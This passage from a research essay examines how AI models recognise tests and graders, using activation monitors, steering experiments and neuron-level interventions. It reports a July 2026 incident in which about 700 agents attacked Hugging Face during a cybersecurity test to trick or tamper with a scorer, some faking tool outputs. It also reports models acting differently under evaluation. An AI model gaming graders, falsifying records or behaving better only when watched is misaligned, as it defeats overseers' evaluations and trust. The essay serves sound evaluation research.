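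Such statements are informative, but they miss cases. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without reasoning openly about graders.

Developers therefore also look at activations. Højmark and colleagues report that an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used a tool that puts activations into words, and checked it with linear probes. Unspoken awareness of a grader was more common in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. It mostly looked like a passive belief that somebody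 would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to act on purpose to satisfy the grader.

Two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both could be detecting the kind of task rather than a thought about grading. A third method, sparse autoencoders, failed to measure grader awareness. Anthropic suggested that either the right features were missing or its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

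An intervention can show whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Suppressing the representation of that awareness tests whether it is necessary for good behaviour, which should get worse if it is. Strengthening the representation tests whether it is sufficient, in which case a model in ordinary use should start to behave as it does in tests.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues tried suppression on a case with a known answer. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use, and to treat a cue as a sure sign of a test. Then they shifted the model's activations along a direction they had found before this training. The model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. Suppression can therefore work,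 at least for a simple habit that researchers have planted.

No one deliberately trained evaluation awareness into commercial models. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos's activations and then studied the effect of suppressing it. The June card reports a similar study of grader awareness. The researchers built three directions by contrasting prompts and steered the model away from each. Three behaviours that the researchers thought graders encouraged became less common, and the model earned less reward in training environments. Most of the effects were superficial, such as changes in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

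This is evidence that the representation has some influence, and mildly good news about how much depends on it. The news is only mildly good because the steering may not have removed the awareness, since three directions may not cover every place where the model represents it.

The card also reports that when Anthropic made the training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding behaviours changed considerably, while grader awareness fell modestly at most. Something else in the environments must have been affecting those behaviours. Somebody who had seen only the steering experiment might have attributed them entirely to awareness.

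The shorter version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's findings as results about grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. Anthropic's findings fit well with the paper's own, but they come from different models. To connect them, researchers would have to suppress the grader representation in a model that had been given the contrasting documents. If the reward-seeking depends on that representation, the gap in behavior that the documents produce should shrink.

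### Seven hundred agents and their reasons

Investigators sometimes have to infer a motive after the fact, without an experiment. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

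The investigators took the agents' reasons for joining from their chains of thought. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted the solution to a particular task, or wanted shared equipment and passwords. Greenblatt only ranks the stated reasons, and most agents may not have had the most common one.

The transcripts are open to doubt because the agents had been working on ways to falsify them, and more than 7% contained faked tool outputs. But the fakes that the investigators saw were all crude trials, and the investigators found no successful change to the underlying record for the week they studied. The agents' actions also fit the stated reason. They set traps that would report how the scorer worked, and recruited some agents to trigger the traps by ending their own runs.

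That detail supports the claim that the agents wanted information about the scorer, but it fits less well with simple reward-seeking, because an agent that ends its run early may be giving up its own score to help the others. One could describe the group as the reward-seeker or suppose that the agents had learned to cooperate, and the stated reasons are consistent with either explanation.

Some decisions can be made without settling the agents' motive. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Preventing a repeat does depend on the motive, because hiding the scorer better would help only if the agents were trying to reach it.

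### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s several research groups tried to teach apes to use language, and some reported remarkable success. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects, reviewed videotapes of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim had often repeated signs his teachers had just made. Confidence in the whole field fell sharply.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) find the same three faults in research on apes and research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend: attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes and description, and lacking a strong theory. They urge AI researchers to avoid all three. They were working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so they do not dismiss the risks.

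The complaint about anecdotes fits the odd-number transcript and the chain of thought about a suspicious score, because a striking example doesn't show how often such things happen or what else could have produced them. The complaint fits the promise experiment much less well, since that had about 300 runs per condition. The experiment also had a control that was unavailable to the ape researchers, who could not make two identical copies of Nim, teach them opposite things about their trainer and compare the results. Nim's teachers unintentionally prompted his answers, and a set of documents could likewise prompt a model, but each copy of o3 read about both parties and both preferences.

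Human language is harder to keep out of claims about what a model is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader, which can be measured without assuming that a model wants things as a person does. But readers may still associate other expectations with words like "seeking", "promise" and "lie". If they read that a model seeks reward, they may expect it to plan ahead, resist correction or try to take over the grading, and a gap in coding style is very little evidence for any of that. The researchers themselves raise some of these possibilities as things a reward-seeker might do.

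Some of the people working on the problem seem to agree with the critics about theory. Apollo Research, whose staff led both the reward-seeking experiment and the new framework, wrote in December 2026 that qualitative arguments "currently dominate the discussion" of why traits spread in training. Apollo's prediction about varied training is one that a result could count against, and the ape researchers seldom made claims of that kind.

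## How far the precedent carries over

The ape-language studies are a discouraging precedent for claims about what a model is trying to do. The chemiosmotic hypothesis seems more hopeful, because biochemists accepted a hidden cause on indirect evidence and were right about the main point. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between that episode and AI interpretability, and specialists in either field might dispute the one below.

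Two published works make similar comparisons. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by dividing a function into parts, locating the parts and putting the system back together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the field with neuroscience. Neuroscientists once hoped that single cells could explain how the brain recognises a face, then found that much of the information lies in the joint activity of many cells. In one way the brain is a better match for AI than the mitochondrion is, because people disagree about what the activity of a neuron means, as they do about activity inside an AI system.

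### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | In biochemistry | Effect on opinion there | Nearest counterpart in AI research | Strength of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed search for a rival | Nobody could isolate A~C | Confidence in it fell slowly | Dictionaries of features that do not match one another | Weaker, because no definite rival loses |
| Correlation | Protons left mitochondria when electrons flowed | Few people changed their minds | A probe separates test prompts from ordinary ones | Weaker |
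| Removal | Uncouplers and potassium leaks cut ATP production | Some, though critics had other explanations | Suppressing features or neurons | Similar: easier to do, but side effects are harder to exclude |
| Imposed cause | Chloroplasts made ATP after an acid bath | Persuaded many who studied photosynthesis | Swapping Texas features for California ones, or teaching opposite beliefs about a grader | Similar for the capitals, weaker for motives |
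| Rebuilding from parts | Vesicles with a microbe's pump and a cow's enzyme made ATP | Probably the largest | Keeping a few neurons active and holding the rest at their averages | Much weaker |
| Disagreeing measurements | Electrodes found almost no voltage | Very little, since most had already decided | A probe's readings hardly match what the model writes | Harder to interpret |

Unlike a search for a compound, which may find nothing, a sparse autoencoder always returns a dictionary of features. But those dictionaries may disagree with each other. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a large dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Hu and colleagues cite other work in which individual features changed from one training run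 to the next, while the larger subspaces they occupied stayed much the same. The subspaces may therefore be a better guide to the model than the features.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have given no insight into AI behaviour. That goes too far, since the interventions on the capitals question gave some. The article also reports that Google DeepMind researchers have made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Disappointing results with one method count against that method but do not support any particular alternative, whereas the failure to find A~C at least helped the hypotheses that did not need it.

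A pH electrode responds to protons, but it is less clear what a probe detects in a model, so correlation is weaker evidence there. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for test recognition in six open models. Their probe was the average difference in activations between prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, it ranked a benchmark question and an ordinary conversation in the right order more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the probe may have responded to style, since benchmark questions differ from conversations in style as well as purpose.

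Removing part of a model raises the same doubts about side effects as using uncouplers did. Other parts may also compensate for the loss, which makes the removed part look less important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe the opposite error in songbirds. Suddenly silencing one brain region disturbed others, so the birds immediately stopped singing properly, although birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered.

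When experimenters impose a cause, they need to know it is the right one. The acid bath passed this check because it worked with several different acids. Lin and Liu describe an intervention that failed a comparable check. Changing a model's activations along the expected direction produced the expected behaviour, but so did changing them along another direction at right angles to it. The California swap is less open to this doubt, because few unrelated changes would make a model answer "Sacramento". The experiment on o3's beliefs also resembles the acid bath, since the researchers set the supposed cause both ways and compared the results. But they can only estimate how firmly a model holds a belief, whereas the pH of a solution can be confirmed with an electrode.

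The vesicles have no good counterpart in AI research yet. The 200 or so neurons that handled subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were still inside the original model, so they were less like a vesicle than like a mitochondrion with most of its parts switched off. A closer counterpart would be building the proposed steps into a fresh network, or moving the state features from one model into another, and checking whether the output is the right capital.

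Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe with what the models wrote. For individual prompts, the correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models the probe's best result was below the best from random directions. The correlations were low partly because the models hardly ever mentioned a test. Even in the model that did so most, about 94% of answers scored zero, so a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only about 0.4. Yet when the researchers steered three of the models towards the test side of the probe's direction, those models mentioned tests more often.

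Electrodes and ions gave different values for the same mitochondrial voltage, so at least one measurement had to be wrong. But a probe and a transcript can differ and both be right, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This uncertainty already has practical effects. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

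### Results that share an assumption

Suppose a researcher assigns a 50% chance to the claim that recognising a test makes a certain model refuse more requests. The researcher then finds that steering the model's activations along a "test" direction raises refusals, and steering them the opposite way lowers refusals. Each result supports the claim only if the direction represents tests and does not also represent refusal.

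All the probabilities here are invented. Say there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, in which case both results appear whether or not the claim is true. If the assumption holds, each result has a 90% chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 10% chance when it is false. The chance of seeing both results is then

if the claim is true: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.848

if the claim is false: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208

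The results are about four times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 80%. If the results had come from two methods, each with its own 20% chance of a false assumption, they would be about eleven times as likely:

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)² / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)² = 10.8

| What the researcher has | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| One result | 77% |
| Two results that share an assumption | 80% |
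| Three results that share an assumption | 80% |
| Two results with separate assumptions | 92% |
| Two results that share an assumption, and proof that it holds | 99% |

After the first result, repeating the same method adds almost nothing. A different method helps a good deal, and checking the assumption helps most. If the assumption proves false, confidence goes back to 50%, however many results the researcher has collected.

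Biochemists faced the same problem with the reversible pump, which could explain both the acid bath and the vesicles of 1974.

### Reasons to distrust the precedent

People tell Mitchell's story because he was right. Surely many other proposals had as little support as his did in 1961 and have been forgotten, so his story cannot show how often such proposals turn out to be right.

Plausible proposals have a mixed record even in this one history. The chemical intermediate was plausible, and it misled experts for about two decades. Mitchell's mechanism for ATP synthase and his account of cytochrome oxidase also failed. His proton circuit and Q cycle survived, with corrections. All five proposals had able defenders, but five cases are too few to give a success rate.

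Biochemists could keep adding to the evidence between 1965 and 1978 because rat liver mitochondria did not change, but a new AI model may work differently from the last one. Heidari and colleagues followed the Olmo models through several stages of training. The direction that separates tests from ordinary use changed considerably in the first stage after basic text prediction and hardly changed after that, though the effect of steering along it kept growing. A researcher could have reused the direction found after that first stage for the later versions, but would have had to measure its effect again.

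Claims about a circuit's overall algorithm may last longer than claims about the components that carry it out. Hu and colleagues cite circuits whose algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components changed. Similarly, Mitchell's general account of the proton circuit outlasted most of his detailed mechanisms.

Unlike mitochondria, a model may also recognise an experiment. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It chose what users wanted and explained that graders would reward this. Someone who saw only the choice would have counted it as evidence against reward-seeking.

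The two fields also have opposite problems with measurement. Biochemists found the proton-motive force hard to measure, but it had a formula and a unit, and they could compare it with the energy needed to make ATP, as Slater did when he argued against Mitchell in 1971. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that in a model every observation is exact and every experiment perfectly repeatable, yet researchers still have to propose features they cannot see, much as physicists propose particles. A model's recognition that it is being tested has no agreed unit, so nobody can calculate whether there is enough of it to cause a given change in behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement.

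There may not even be an explanation that people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field depends on a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn. One somewhat encouraging case is a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers did come to understand this strategy, though Sharkey and colleagues note that they did so only in retrospect.

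Biochemists also had time to wait. They argued for about fifteen years, and hardly anyone outside the field had to act on the answer. A developer may have only weeks to decide whether to release a model.

### What is easier in a model

Experiments on models take few resources, and researchers can repeat them exactly, whereas Racker's group often could not repeat its own early results. Sharkey and colleagues say that models allow access and control that are impossible in biology.

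Good controls are also easier to make in AI models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B along a test direction changed its results on three tasks, while matched random directions had none of these effects. Biochemists had no equivalent control for dinitrophenol, because they could not make a random uncoupler that was equally strong but unrelated to protons.

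Combinations of parts are also easier to test in a model, where researchers can make many more comparisons like the one Hu and colleagues describe in mice. In that experiment, researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region that prepares movements, and its activity soon recovered, apparently with help from the other side. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The comparison showed that each side could restore the other.

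Researchers may find mistakes sooner as a result. The first proton counts came out in 1965, and Brand's correction followed eleven years later. Lin and Liu discuss a well-known 2023 claim about how the model GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Within a year, other researchers showed that a version of the method behind it could give misleading results.

Repeating an experiment does not remove an error that every repeat shares, as the unrinsed iodine showed. But because AI experiments are easy to repeat, the assumptions behind a result are much easier to test, and AI researchers have less excuse than the biochemists had for leaving one untested.

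### Rules for stating a claim and acting on it

These comparisons suggest five rules for stating a claim about a model:

1. Use the weakest verb that covers the evidence. A correlation supports "contains information about", an imposed cause supports "can produce", and a clean removal test supports "contributes to". To say "is the mechanism of", a researcher also has to rule out the alternatives.
2. Name the assumption that is most likely to be false, and work out how the conclusion would change if it were.
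3. Count independent assumptions, not results.
4. Name a rival explanation and find a case in which it predicts something different.
5. Limit the claim to the models and prompts tested, and repeat the main test after each release.

The first rule would change many papers. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. Some of the ambiguity came from verbs such as "encodes", which can suggest that the model uses information when a probe has only detected it.

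Lin and Liu propose something close to the second rule. They want authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one of them and explain what follows if it fails. They checked ten papers and found that none had a section for such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but that result means little because the people checking them saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year.

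Using the wrong volume for a mitochondrion only changes the estimated voltage. But if a "test" direction also represents refusal, the claim that recognizing a test causes refusal may be left without evidence.

Biochemistry offers less help with deciding when to act, since so little depended on the answer. The usual rule for decisions under uncertainty is to take a precaution if

chance that the danger is real > cost of the precaution / harm it would prevent

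Suppose an extra round of testing costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 20 units if a danger is real. The testing is worth doing if the chance of danger is more than 5%, so a developer should drop it only when at least 95% sure that it is unnecessary. Being 80% confident in a warning is therefore more than enough reason to test, and a developer who is 80% confident in a reassurance should still test, because a 20% chance of danger remains. The figures for cost and harm are invented, and the real ones may be harder to estimate than the probability.

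### Does recognising a test make a model refuse?

Several studies had found that steering a model towards treating its situation as a test makes it refuse more harmful requests. This suggests a model might look safer in tests than it is in ordinary use. But that inference assumes the steering direction does not also encode refusal, which is doubtful. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check this assumption.

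They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activations differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same chain of thought, then fixed each of those neurons' activations at its average for the other sentences. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the rates at which QwQ-32B and three versions of Olmo 3 mentioned tests fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

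QwQ-32B also refused less often, even on questions where it never mentioned a test with or without the intervention. On those questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. That drop therefore cannot be explained by the model no longer reading its own remarks about being tested before it answered.

They then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of each layer's output that lay along a known refusal direction. The model still hardly mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back. The intervention's direct effect on refusal thus accounted for about half of the drop, while the missing remarks about tests accounted for at most a tenth. The rest could come from silent recognition of the test or from some other change inside the model.

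The direct share may be even larger, because the researchers acknowledge that one direction does not capture everything that produces refusal. The evidence for silent recognition is also thin. Before the model began reasoning, fixing 30,000 chosen neurons lowered a probe's score for test recognition by 1.98, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop therefore did not depend on which neurons were fixed.

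The first rule allows the claim that in QwQ-32B, neurons linked to mentioning a test also contribute to refusal. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the model refuses because it recognises the test. The rival explanation, that the same neurons carry both recognition and refusal, accounts for about half of the effect and could account for more. Earlier steering results that rely on the same assumption should count for less until someone checks it in those models.

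The effect may even be reversed in other models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards "test" made harmful requests succeed more often, while steering it towards ordinary use made it safer. The shift was about 7.5 percentage points. Either the two models respond to tests in opposite ways, or the two interventions changed different things. A result from an earlier version of a model also may not apply to the released one. Feng and colleagues found that Olmo 3 mentioned tests much more often after reinforcement learning than at the two training stages before it.

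Developers can already use some of this. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests in a test and 50% after researchers suppress these neurons. The 50% figure would underestimate refusal in ordinary use if suppressing the neurons also weakened refusal itself. If that caused half of the fall, the better estimate is 55%, assuming the other half came from the model no longer recognising the test. This evidence could justify running more realistic tests, because unnecessary testing is a much smaller mistake than releasing a model that refuses much less than expected. It would not justify removing a safeguard because the corrected estimate looks better.
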